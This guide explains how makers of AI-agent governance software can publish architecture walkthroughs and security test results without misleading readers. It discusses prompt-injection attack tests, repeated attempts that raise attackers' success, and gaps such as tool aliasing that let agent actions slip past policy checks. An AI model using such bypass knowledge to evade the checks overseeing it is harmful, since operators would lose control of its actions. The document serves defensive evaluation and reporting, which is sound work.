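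After a fix is released, the danger depends on whether operators install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Suppose operators need ten days to install an update and attackers need thirty to develop an attack from it. All the operators are protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, operators are exposed for nine days. Some systems may stay exposed indefinitely. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

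The gateway's maker should assume that publishing a fix reveals the flaw, because attackers can examine the new code. Fixing the flaw silently would leave operators unaware that the update was urgent. The maker should release a clear warning with the fix, which operators should be able to install the same day. It can hold back working attack code for longer, since operators don't need that code to update.

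Even a well-planned release may need further fixes. Two days after the October patches, somebody disclosed another critical PHP flaw, which was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). The fix came later that day with six others, one of which corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Operators who had followed all of October's advice had to update again.

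## How an architecture walkthrough is sanitised

The publication rule applies to one detail at a time. An architecture walkthrough uses many details together to explain how a product works, so a cut that looks harmless in one sentence can change the walkthrough's overall claims. The editor has to remove sensitive details without changing those claims or their scope.

### What a walkthrough has to contain

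Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists what to know about a system before looking for threats: its processes, data stores, data flows, and the outside parties that interact with it. In the example gateway, the policy check and the approval service are processes, and the policy files and the log are data stores. The agent, the manager and the payment system are outside parties. A useful walkthrough also covers the trust boundaries data crosses, the check at each boundary, and what happens when a check fails.

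AegisAgent's security model has a table of nine trust boundaries, B1 to B9, and the control at each. The version below is shortened, and its last column comes from other parts of the same document.

| Boundary | Check | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B1: user or application to agent | None; AegisAgent treats the caller as untrusted | Outside the product's scope |
| B2: agent to SDK | The SDK intercepts every tool call | The SDK blocks an action that differs from the approved one |
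| B3: SDK to gateway | The agent's token and the customer's identifier | If the gateway is unreachable, the SDK refuses risky actions and those that change something |
| B4: gateway to database | A private connection on the same computer | The gateway denies high-risk actions if it cannot write to the log |
| B5: gateway to outside tool | A stored hash of the tool server's description | A changed description triggers a downgrade and an alert |
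| B6: gateway to approver | A signature on the reply and a check of the approver's identity | The gateway refuses expired and used approvals |
| B7: one customer's data to another's | The customer's identifier in every query | The gateway answers "not found", which doesn't reveal whether the record exists |
| B8: incident records to language model | The model receives records as data and has no tools | The model's text is only displayed, so it cannot affect an action |
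| B9: incident response to gateway controls | Authentication and a log entry for every intervention | An outage weakens monitoring but lets no action through |

B7 shows that a trust boundary can lie inside one database rather than between two machines. The identifier in each query may be all that separates the two customers' records. Including B1 is useful even though that boundary has no check, because an operator who reads the entry knows to put another control there.

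AegisAgent describes most of the failure behaviour two sections after the boundaries, so readers have to match the two lists themselves. Putting the lists side by side also exposes gaps. For example, the document does not specify what the gateway does with an approval whose signature is wrong. Refusal is the obvious answer, but a walkthrough should state it. Worse, the accompanying diagram has an arrow from the outside tool to the human approver, as if the tool ran before the approval. A numbered path, like the five steps of the furniture retailer's refund, makes such mistakes easier to notice.

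### Looking for threats at each boundary

The threat model of Microsoft's toolkit is based on STRIDE, a checklist for finding threats from a description of a system. *The Threats To Our Products*, an early internal Microsoft memo, recommended that all the company's product teams use STRIDE during design, before they looked for weaknesses in the finished code. The explanations in the first column below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and the last column comes from the toolkit's threat model.

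| Category | Example in the gateway | Main defences in Microsoft's toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: using somebody else's identity | An intruder logs in as a manager and approves a refund | Cryptographic identities that agents must prove to each other |
| Tampering: changing stored or moving data without permission | Somebody changes the account number after approval | Signatures and hash-chained logs |
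| Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A manager denies having approved 450 dollars | An audit trail and tools for replaying events |
| Information disclosure: showing data to people who should not have it | The approval screen shows bank details to the whole shop | Limits on what each agent can access |
| Denial of service: making a system unusable for its proper users | Thousands of false requests bury the real ones | Rate limits, a kill switch and automatic cut-offs for failing agents |
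| Elevation of privilege: gaining more power than one was given | The customer-service agent obtains the finance team's permissions | Privilege rings, allow and deny rules, and approvals |

A thorough team asks all six questions at each of the toolkit's four boundaries, which makes 24 questions. Microsoft publishes one example for each category, so a reader cannot tell whether the team considered, for example, repudiation between two agents. The table of defences also omits version numbers, which would matter in the last row because the privilege rings did not enforce real isolation before version 3.6.0.

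STRIDE works well for finding attacks but less well for finding configuration mistakes, which Microsoft lists separately. One of these mistakes is tool aliasing, where somebody registers a tool under an unexpected name. If the policy forbids "delete_record" and the same tool is also registered as "cleanup", a call to "cleanup" doesn't match the rule and goes through. Microsoft recommends strict mode, which blocks unrecognised tools, and rules that match patterns instead of exact names.

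The maker can also use STRIDE to test the walkthrough itself. If an outsider can't ask the six questions at each boundary because the text doesn't show what crosses it, the maker has cut too much.

### The Common Criteria rule

Makers of other security products have had a written rule for sanitising since 2006, under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A maker seeking a certificate writes a Security Target, which describes the product, the threats it counters, the assumptions it makes and its security functions. Evaluators assess the product against it. The certification report must include the Security Target, which may contain design details the maker doesn't want to publish.

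The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's two-page procedure *ST sanitising for publication* (April 2006) lets the maker publish a shortened version of the Security Target, called an ST-lite. It goes through the Security Target part by part and allows the maker to remove or paraphrase "proprietary technical information".

| Part of the Security Target | What the public version must do |
|---|---|
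| Introduction | Keep it, with an identifier that distinguishes the short version from the full one |
| Description of the product | May shorten it and leave out design detail |
| Assumptions, threats and organisational policies | Keep all of them |
| Security objectives | Keep all of them |
| Security requirements | Publish all of them, though proprietary detail may come out of the refinements and notes |
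| Summary of how the product meets the requirements | Name every security function, but may leave out design detail |
| Claims to meet a standard set of requirements | Keep them |
| Rationale, which argues that the parts fit together | May remove proprietary detail |

Whatever these rules allow, the ST-lite must be "a real representation" of the complete document, so it cannot omit anything a reader needs to understand the product's security properties or the scope of the evaluation. A maker that followed the table but dropped an important limit when paraphrasing the product description would still fail this requirement.

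The procedure uses "proprietary" for both commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker. Not separating these two motives for cutting material matters less here than it would elsewhere, because neither entitles the maker to cut an assumption or a threat.

The evaluators work from the complete Security Target. Nobody formally evaluates the ST-lite, but the evaluator or the certification body checks it against the full text. The certification body must also approve it for publication. The certification report refers to both versions, so readers know that a longer one exists.

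In 2024 the European Union copied the rule almost word for word into the regulation for its own Common Criteria certificates, and made the certification body responsible for ensuring that the two versions agree. The 2006 procedure forbids any reduction of the assumptions and threats because all of them are necessary to understand the scope, but the 2024 text forbids it only "in so far as that information is necessary", a loophole that could let a maker argue that a particular assumption isn't necessary.

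### A gateway between classified networks

A recent ST-lite covers TSF 201, a filter made by the defence and electronics company Thales that does a similar job to the example gateway. The filter sits between two networks, one of which handles more highly classified information (up to NATO Secret), and lets a message out of that network only if the message complies with the rules in a signed file.

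Thales' *Security Target for TSF 201 Lite* (5 February 2026) cites the 2006 procedure as the basis for its sanitising. It describes the product's components in just two sentences, as a filter consisting of separated nodes that run on dedicated hardware. An engineer could not copy the filter from this description, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about its internals.

The rest of the document discloses much more. It describes every external connection, including the indicator lights, and keeps six assumptions, seven threats and thirteen security functions. One assumption is that the relevant authorities have checked each rule file before signing it, so a signed file can be trusted to be correct. One threat is an insider who smuggles secrets out inside messages that the rules allow. To counter this, the filter counts permitted messages and records an event when the rate exceeds a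 threshold. Thales discloses that the threshold exists and that the rule file sets it, but gives no values.

If the filter detects a serious fault, it closes its network connections and restarts. Thales claims that the filter can handle "single failures" without letting secrets through. The next sentence restates this as "If the TOE fails, it will fail in a safe manner" (TOE, or target of evaluation, means the product). This claim is broader because it omits "single" and so would also cover two faults at once. Little harm is done while the two sentences appear together, but an editor who kept only the second sentence would have changed the guarantee.

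### Writing for the public from the start

Makers of encryption products instead have their modules tested against FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys). NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that independent laboratories test each module and a joint US-Canadian programme reviews the results. US agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, so makers who want their business have a strong reason to get their modules validated.

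Each cryptographic module needs a "non-proprietary security policy", which the maker writes without trade secrets rather than redacting a longer text. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements* (Hawes, Calis and Crombie, 2023) specifies the policy's twelve sections and their order. The maker must define the module's boundary precisely and, for software, include a diagram of where the module sits in relation to the operating system. The maker must also list the connections, user roles, self-tests and every error state, with the signal that indicates each error state.

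One of the smaller requirements would improve most walkthroughs of governance software. The maker must mark any section that doesn't apply as not applicable, and write "None" if it has excluded no components from the boundary. In an ordinary architecture overview, readers can't tell whether a missing topic is irrelevant, forgotten or deliberately hidden.

The other requirement concerns bypass, a function that lets data through without encryption. If a module has one, the policy must describe the two independent actions that turn it on and how an operator can check whether it is on. In the example gateway, the equivalent would be any setting that lets refunds through unchecked. A mandatory heading for such settings might have led someone at Anthropic to document the one that left its classifiers off for eleven months.

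The format is weaker on defences against attacks that the standard doesn't otherwise cover. For these defences, Hawes and colleagues require about as much detail as an advertising brochure gives. This keeps sensitive design details out of the document, but a buyer should give the description about as much weight as advertising.

### Sanitising a paragraph of the gateway's design

Suppose the maker of the example gateway has an internal design document for version 2.5, which adds running totals for each customer. An editor has to decide whether to keep, generalise or remove each of the eight sentences below, which make up one paragraph of the document.

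| Internal sentence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends each refund request to the gateway, which runs on the servers refund-gw-1 and refund-gw-2. | Generalise | Readers need the path of the request; the server names would mainly help an intruder |
| The gateway holds any refund above 200 dollars and releases it only if its SHA-256 hash matches that of the refund a manager approved. | Keep | This is the central check, and it doesn't depend on secrecy |
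| The gateway fetches the payment system's password from the "pay" folder of the password store, using the account svc-refund, and never passes it to the agent. | Generalise | Keeping the password from the agent is a security property; the folder and account name aren't |
| The operator must block every other route from the agent to the payment system, because the gateway cannot detect one. | Keep | This is an assumption, and only the operator can make it true |
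| The detector holds a customer's refunds once they reach 600 dollars in seven days. | Generalise | The detector is a security function, but the exact figures would help somebody stay below them |
| If the log database does not answer within 800 milliseconds, the gateway refuses the refund, unless the operator has chosen to fail open. | Generalise | Operators need both outcomes but can find the exact time in the settings |
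| Attachments above 40 megabytes can stop the approval screen from loading (ticket 4127, fix due in version 2.6). | Generalise | Operators need a precaution; the details would help somebody block approvals |
| The payments team rewrote the approval service in March after an outage at Northfield Furniture. | Remove | It names a customer and doesn't help anyone judge the present version |

The public paragraph then reads:

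> The agent sends each refund request to the gateway. The gateway holds any refund above 200 dollars and releases it only if its SHA-256 hash matches that of the refund a manager approved. The gateway never passes the payment system's password to the agent. The operator must block every other route from the agent to the payment system, because the gateway cannot detect one. A detector also holds a customer's refunds once they reach a set total within a set period. If the log database does not respond in time, the gateway refuses the refund, unless the operator has chosen to fail open. Operators should limit attachments to 10 megabytes.

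The editor removed very little, mostly names and numbers that could be cut without affecting the sentences around them. Before removing the last internal sentence, the editor should also check whether the outage revealed a failure mode that version 2.5 still has. If so, the limitations page should describe it without naming the customer.

To apply the Common Criteria test, the maker could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the original to read the public paragraph and explain what the gateway checks, what has to be true for the check to work, and what happens if the log is down. A second colleague answers the same questions from the internal paragraph. The second set of answers will be more detailed, but if the first colleague answers "yes" where the second answers "only if", the editor has cut too much. The maker should also search its other public documents for the removed details, since hiding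 the 600-dollar total achieves little if it appears in a screenshot in the installation guide.

### How a cut can change the claim

Suppose a different editor wants a paragraph that sounds more confident:

> All refund requests pass through the gateway, which releases no refund above 200 dollars without a manager's approval. If the log database does not respond in time, the gateway rejects the refund.

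This version reveals no secrets and reads better than the first, but it replaces the sentence about other routes with "all refund requests pass through the gateway". That presents the operator's task as a fact about the operator's network, which the maker cannot know. This version also omits the option to fail open.

Let *P* be the property that no refund above 200 dollars reaches the payment system without a recorded approval. Let *A* be the assumption that the agent has no other route, and *B* the assumption that the operator has set the gateway to fail closed. Leaving aside the other assumptions, the internal document claims

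*A* and *B* → *P*,

while the confident version claims simply *P*. Cutting an assumption makes a claim stronger than the evidence behind it. Cutting part of *P* makes the claim weaker, so the reader may be too cautious or buy another product, but won't rely on protection that isn't there. An editor in doubt should therefore cut from the promise before the conditions. (The Common Criteria rule doesn't allow that either, since it requires every security function to stay.)

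At the furniture retailer, an engineer who read the confident version would see no need to look for a second refund route. The gateway's log wouldn't show one either, because refunds sent that way would never reach the gateway.

A subtler version replaces the assumptions with "when correctly configured". This makes the claim conditional again, and it may technically be true, but the operator can't check a condition without knowing what it is. After a loss, the maker can always argue that something wasn't configured correctly.

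### Three levels of openness

How much editing a walkthrough needs depends on what else the maker publishes. In October 2024 Anthropic published 17 short entries describing the security measures it planned for its more dangerous future models. For example, access to a model's weights would be temporary and need more than one person's authorisation. The entries also included decoys, such as fake model weights, to catch intruders. Anthropic said it had balanced transparency against protecting sensitive security details, and it called the plans non-binding.

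The 17 entries list controls without showing where each one sits, what passes through it or what happens if it fails, so an outsider could not use them to do a STRIDE analysis. Leaving this out was defensible for a company protecting its own computers, because no reader had to configure anything. The same page gave more detail about the planned safeguards against misuse, which it presented as four layers in order: access controls, real-time filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. An operator of governance software would need at least that much detail, plus the assumptions behind it.

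AegisAgent is at the other extreme, since anyone can read its code. Its security model links 14 properties to the files that implement them. For instance, three files implement the refusal to act when the gateway is unreachable, one for each programming language the SDK supports. A researcher could compare them to see whether all three refuse the same calls. The document also gives the exact trigger for the runaway-agent alarm, which is ten or more actions in 30 seconds. The vendor of a closed product might remove that figure, but removing it here would protect little because the detection rules are in the public code.

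Public code shows what a program should do, but not whether the copy on a server was built from that code. An operator who installs AegisAgent can build it from the source, but a customer of a service that runs on the maker's computers cannot. Apple tried to solve this problem with Private Cloud Compute.

Private Cloud Compute is a set of servers that handle Apple AI requests too demanding for the user's device. It is an AI service, not governance software, but few makers of any kind have opened such a system so far. Apple's introductory post, *Private Cloud Compute*, set strict requirements. For example, Apple's own staff must have no way around the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and an attacker must be unable to target one chosen user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.

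In October 2024 Apple gave outsiders the means to check such claims. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide to the components, the path of a request and how the protections hold up in various attacks. Researchers can also download each release's software images and run them on a Mac in a "virtual research environment" that differs only slightly from the real servers. Apple published the source code of only certain key components, under a limited licence. For the rest, researchers have to work from the compiled programs, which are harder to read but are what the servers run.

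A public log connects these images to the real servers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that before sending any data, a user's device checks cryptographically that the server runs only software listed in the log. A false statement in the security guide would therefore be risky for Apple, because researchers could compare it with the software. Apple also offers up to $1 million for attacks that break the promises, in categories that match the main threats in the guide.

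In July 2026 the security company Sentry reported that one of its researchers had used the research environment to find a serious flaw in the software that prepares the servers for use. The flaw compromised the system's privacy and security guarantees, and Apple paid 150,000 dollars for the discovery. Reading the guide carefully would probably not have been enough to find it. The case also shows a limit of the public log, which can prove which software a server runs but not that the software is free of mistakes. Attackers can use the same environment, so Apple is relying on researchers to find most flaws first, and one case doesn't show that they will.

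A copy running on a researcher's Mac can't show how Apple sets up and looks after the real servers. For that, Apple commissions an independent audit and publishes a report every quarter covering the previous twelve months. The auditor examines the controls over how Apple prepares, verifies and protects the servers, but gives no opinion on the AI services that run on them.

Few makers of governance software could afford all of this, and many don't need it. If operators install the gateway on their own computers, they already have the program, and so does any attacker who buys a copy. The maker can publish a hash of each release and invite researchers to test the software, at little cost. If the gateway runs on the maker's servers, customers have little evidence besides the walkthrough, so the maker should be more reluctant to remove details from it.

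## How test results can be published

An architecture walkthrough describes the checks a product should make. Somebody has to test the product to find out whether it makes them and whether an attacker can get around them. Makers like to reduce the results to one percentage, which is easy to quote but means little by itself.

### What a figure needs beside it

Suppose the example gateway has a filter that scans customers' e-mails for hidden instructions, and the maker advertises that the filter "blocks 98 percent of attacks". A reader needs eight more details to interpret that figure.

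| Detail | Entry for the filter | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Gateway 2.5, filter of 3 June | An update can change the result |
| Configuration | Default settings, enforcement on | A stricter setting blocks more of everything |
| Threat tested | Hidden instructions that ask for a refund | The result doesn't cover a stolen manager's password |
| Sample size | 50 scenarios | A few scenarios can't represent many kinds of attack |
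| Attempts allowed | 20 per scenario | Persistent attackers succeed more often |
| Attacker knowledge | Public documents and every refusal, but no thresholds | An insider might do better |
| False alarms | 6 of 400 honest e-mails blocked | A filter that blocks everything stops every attack |
| Scoring method | An attack succeeds if money reaches a test account | Counting every suspicious reply would give another rate |

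With these details, the maker can report that 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, in 4 of the 50 scenarios.

The same model can produce very different test results in different settings. VentureBeat compared two results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A reader who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk for an agent that clicks through web pages.

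### Conformance, attack and performance tests

A conformance test checks whether the product follows its own rules. If the retailer's policy forbids refunds above 2,000 dollars, the gateway should refuse a request for 2,001 dollars every time. The only acceptable result is 100 percent, because any failure is a bug.

In an attack test, people or programs look for a way around the protection. The result depends on how skilled they are, and a more skilled attacker may get through later. A performance benchmark measures speed or capacity and doesn't show whether the protection works.

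Passing 500 conformance tests does not mean a gateway has resisted 500 attacks, because nobody was trying to get past it. There is less official guidance on attack tests. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document that leaves out red-team tests and tests of agents, both of which governance software needs. The document does note that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to more specialised guides, including one by METR.

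### Microsoft's 26.67 percent

Microsoft promotes its Agent Governance Toolkit partly by comparing it with prompt-only safety, in which a developer instructs the model not to do anything harmful. In an April 2026 post for developers, Microsoft described a test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial and 15 valid. Prompt-only safety had a "26.67% policy violation rate".

The post doesn't give the number of violations, and its rate of 26.67 percent could mean either 12 of 45 or 16 of 60. Only an adversarial prompt can produce a violation, so 16 violations would mean that 36 percent of the 45 attacks had succeeded. Microsoft's *Benchmark* defines the rate in its methodology as the share of prohibited actions that the system allowed, and it lists 12 violations, so the denominator is 45.

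A sample of 45 leaves a lot of room for chance. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* tests, the 95 percent Wilson interval is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p̂* = 12/45 and *n* = 45, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 16 to 41 percent. The two decimal places in "26.67%" imply far more precision than the data support, since one more violation would have raised the rate by 2.2 percentage points.

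The interval is also valid only if the prompts are a random sample of the attacks that matter. The test uses 15 prompts from each of three categories: direct commands such as deleting a database table, jailbreaks, and false claims of authority or urgency. Real attackers wouldn't split their attempts evenly among these categories.

A larger problem is that the prompt-only baseline was a program that, according to the methodology, "simulates an LLM". Its average response time was 0.02 milliseconds, whereas Microsoft puts a typical call to a real model at 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. The 26.67 percent failure rate is therefore that of the program, not of a language model, and a larger sample would only measure the program's failure rate more precisely.

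Microsoft's description of the stand-in doesn't quite fit the result either. Microsoft says the program catches about 80 percent of direct commands and only about 30 percent of jailbreaks. With 15 prompts in each category, it would miss about 3 direct commands and 10 or 11 jailbreaks, which is already more than 12 misses before counting the third category.

Microsoft concluded that instructions alone should not be treated as a security boundary. That is good advice, and Mirantis gives its customers the same warning about Lens Agents, but this benchmark isn't evidence for it. A useful comparison would test a real, named model several times on each prompt.

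### What zero failures can show

The toolkit itself allowed none of the 45 prohibited actions. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result, which is 6.4 percent for 45 tests. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as 3/*n*, or about 6.7 percent here. A product that allows one prohibited action in 15 would therefore have about a 4.5 percent chance of passing all 45 tests. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, a maker would need about 300 tests without a failure.

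The same rule applies to false alarms. The toolkit blocked none of the 15 valid requests, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. Microsoft aimed for a rate below 5 percent and describes anything above 10 percent as too restrictive for practical use. The test was too small to show that the toolkit met the target, which would have taken about 60 valid requests without a false alarm.

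The toolkit's half of the comparison was closer to a conformance test, so even these limits may be the wrong way to read the result. The test configuration allowed the agent to run only SELECT database queries, which read data without changing it, and to open files in only one folder. A request to delete a table breaks those rules by definition. The check returns the same result every time, so repeating the request adds no information. The test's value depends on whether its cases cover enough different inputs. The gap Shaw found in Oathpost, for example, affected only a small class of unusual inputs.

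The test also couldn't detect harm that the rules permit. If an attacker had used a SELECT query to read customers' addresses, the toolkit could have allowed it and still scored zero violations, because the query would not have broken the database rule.

Microsoft deserves credit for publishing all 60 prompts, the code and the definitions, because without them nobody outside the company could have found these problems. In another post, about its Agent Control Specification, Microsoft describes a better procedure, in which teams freeze the test cases, change one thing at a time and run every version against them, measuring both the forbidden behaviour and the permitted behaviour that the product has to preserve.

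### What happens when attackers try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1 percent success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A system that blocks 99 percent of attacks is therefore weakly protected if it lets people keep trying.

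In practice attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten, and 63 percent within 100. The formula gives a fairly close 38 percent for ten attempts, but more than 99 percent for 100. Attacks on some targets apparently kept failing, however often they were repeated.

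Anthropic's July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern more clearly, because it gives both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and no additional safeguards. The last column applies the formula as if every scenario were equally hard and every attempt independent.

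| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5 percent per attempt in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The 7.5 percent rate is the relevant one for an operator whose agent does similar work to that scenario, so a maker should publish results by scenario or category as well as an average.

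Assuming independence can also be wrong in ways that help the attacker. Attackers learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. An attack that works on one customer's gateway will probably work on others with the same version and settings, so 400 gateways can fail together. But an operator may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

Clustering also widens the margin of error. If a maker treats the 2,800 computer-use attempts as independent, the 95 percent interval for the success rate is about 0.3 to 0.9 percent. A fairer method is to draw 14 whole scenarios at random with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this many times. That gives an interval from zero to about 1.6 percent, and even this depends on one broken scenario. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of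 resampling when runs share a task.

The same work proposes that makers publish one record for each attempt so that readers can calculate how the danger changes with the number of attempts. The records would also show where testers ran out of attempts, which does not prove that the attack could never work. None of the published evaluations and incident reports it audited contains enough information for this calculation.

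### A system card as a model

Anthropic answers most of the eight questions in its agent-security results. It names the model and states which safeguards were on, how many attempts the attacker had, what counted as success and what the attacker knew. In the computer-use test, an automated tool from Gray Swan improved its attacks directly against the test scenarios. Anthropic explains that this deliberately favors the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

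For the coding test, the attack tool had already practised on the same scenarios with an earlier set of models. In the headline comparison, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8 to 0.56 percent for Opus 5. If those earlier models included Opus 4.8, some of the improvement may come from the tool's lack of practice on Opus 5.

The card also includes a difference that Anthropic says cannot be distinguished from chance. When Anthropic switched on its prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the attack success rate in one computer-use configuration rose from 0.39 to 0.43 percent, a single extra success in 2,800 attempts. Publishing success rates both by attempt and by scenario is useful here as well, because a company that published only one could choose the more flattering one. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test,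 the probes slightly reduced the rate of successful attempts, from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. Using all 1,290 attempts would lower that limit to 0.23 percent, but only if the ten attempts in each scenario were independent, and the other results show that they probably weren't.

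The tables don't show how often the safeguards blocked harmless work, so a reader can't judge how much usefulness was lost to reach zero. A buyer comparing products would need that rate before deciding whether to leave the safeguards on.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic had published results for four settings, with repeated attempts in three of them. OpenAI had published a single score for one setting, and Google had published none. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks. Nobody could rank the four companies from these figures. By publishing the most, Anthropic also gave its critics the most material to quote.

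### Under a tenth of a millisecond

A performance figure can be accurate but describe only part of the product. When Microsoft (2026) launched the toolkit on 2 April, it advertised a policy engine that intercepts every action and finishes 99% of its checks in under 0.1 milliseconds.

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), dated two days later, supports that claim only for the policy check, which took 0.032 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The complete sequence also evaluates the agent's trust score, checks its privilege ring and writes a log entry. It took 0.069 milliseconds at the median and 0.416 at the 99th percentile, four times the advertised limit. Writing the log entry accounted for about two-thirds of the median time.

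On the limitations page, Microsoft says that the advertised figure covers only policy evaluation, but that for a single agent in a single process this number "is the full overhead". Microsoft's measurements show that this is true of the median but not of the slowest actions.

The benchmark also excluded the network and any reading or writing of files. A gateway that waits for the log entry to be saved to disk, as the furniture retailer's does, would take longer, and an action that needs a manager's approval could take an hour.

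This would not matter to the retailer, because even 0.416 milliseconds is only 0.2 percent of a model call that takes at least 200 milliseconds. The benchmark page is much better evidence than the announcement, because it gives the processor, the software version, the number of repetitions and the commands to run the benchmark again. Microsoft could have avoided the confusion by advertising "0.07 milliseconds at the median for the full check on one computer, without network or disk".

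### Amazon's "up to" figures

AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises that Automated Reasoning checks identify correct model responses "with up to 99% accuracy" and that the content filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. The page gives no sample size, test method or false-alarm rate for either figure.

A result published as "up to" a percentage gives the highest score but not the lowest. If a filter blocked 88 percent of violent images and 30 percent of threats written as jokes, "up to 88 percent" would still be true. A buyer needs the average score, the score in the worst category and the test conditions.

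"Accuracy" is also ambiguous here. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong.

| Possible meaning of 99 percent | A result that fits it |
|---|---|
| Of the answers the check confirms, 99 percent are correct | It confirms 100 answers, 99 of them correct, and leaves 801 correct answers unconfirmed |
| It classifies 99 percent of all answers correctly | It makes 10 mistakes, all of them wrong answers that it confirms |
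| It confirms 99 percent of the correct answers | It confirms 891 correct answers, and perhaps all 100 wrong ones too |

The third check would be worthless for catching mistakes, although its figure is as high as the others.

The content filters' missing false-alarm rate matters most when harmful material is rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter that blocks 88 percent of the harmful messages and 1 percent of the harmless ones will block 88 harmful messages and 99 harmless ones, so more than half of the messages it blocks are harmless. Amazon lets customers adjust the filters' thresholds, and a stricter threshold usually raises both rates, so nobody can reproduce an 88 percent figure without knowing the threshold used. Customers should test the filters on their own messages, but Amazon could also tell them what it measured.

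### STREAM

AI laboratories have a more detailed reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover what the test is meant to show, how the testers built and scored it, how they got the best performance out of the model, the results, a comparison with human performance, and the developer's interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

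Several of these rules would suit governance software. The report must give the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It should also state in advance which results would change the developer's mind. In one of the worked examples, a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, while a higher score would only mean that more tests are needed. The example gateway's maker could commit before testing to delay a release if more than 3 of 300 attacks succeed, because a limit chosen after seeing the results could too easily be set to fit them.

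McCaslin and colleagues count only information in the report itself. Microsoft's post would lose points under this rule because the 12 violations and the simulated model appear only in the separate methodology document. The rule makes sense because many readers never open that document.

The standard measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could score highly by honestly describing a poor test, but readers could at least see that it was poor. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that their criteria aren't sufficient for red-teaming, so a maker would also have to report what the attacker knew and how many attempts were made.

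*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which came out after them. The aim was to describe how developers report their tests, find specific changes that would help readers understand the results, and learn which recommendations developers might find hard to follow.

### What to publish and what to hold back

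STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for omitting sensitive details, provided that an independent party has seen them and the report includes that party's statement. Developers can also black out parts of sample questions, so that readers learn what kind of task was tested but not how to do it. One of the worked examples removes the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but still shows the question's structure, the approximate length of each removed passage and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test.

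The gateway's maker could divide its own report in a similar way.

| Part of the report | Usually public | Often held back |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Versions, settings, attempts, scoring, and who ran the tests | Access details for the test system |
| Attacks | Categories, the number in each, and examples that no longer work | Attack prompts that still work |
| Test cases | How many, who wrote them and how the maker chose them | The private cases themselves |
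| Filter settings | Which preset the testers used, and how results change with a stricter one | Exact thresholds |
| Results | Successes, attempts and false alarms in each category | Logs that contain the text of working attacks |

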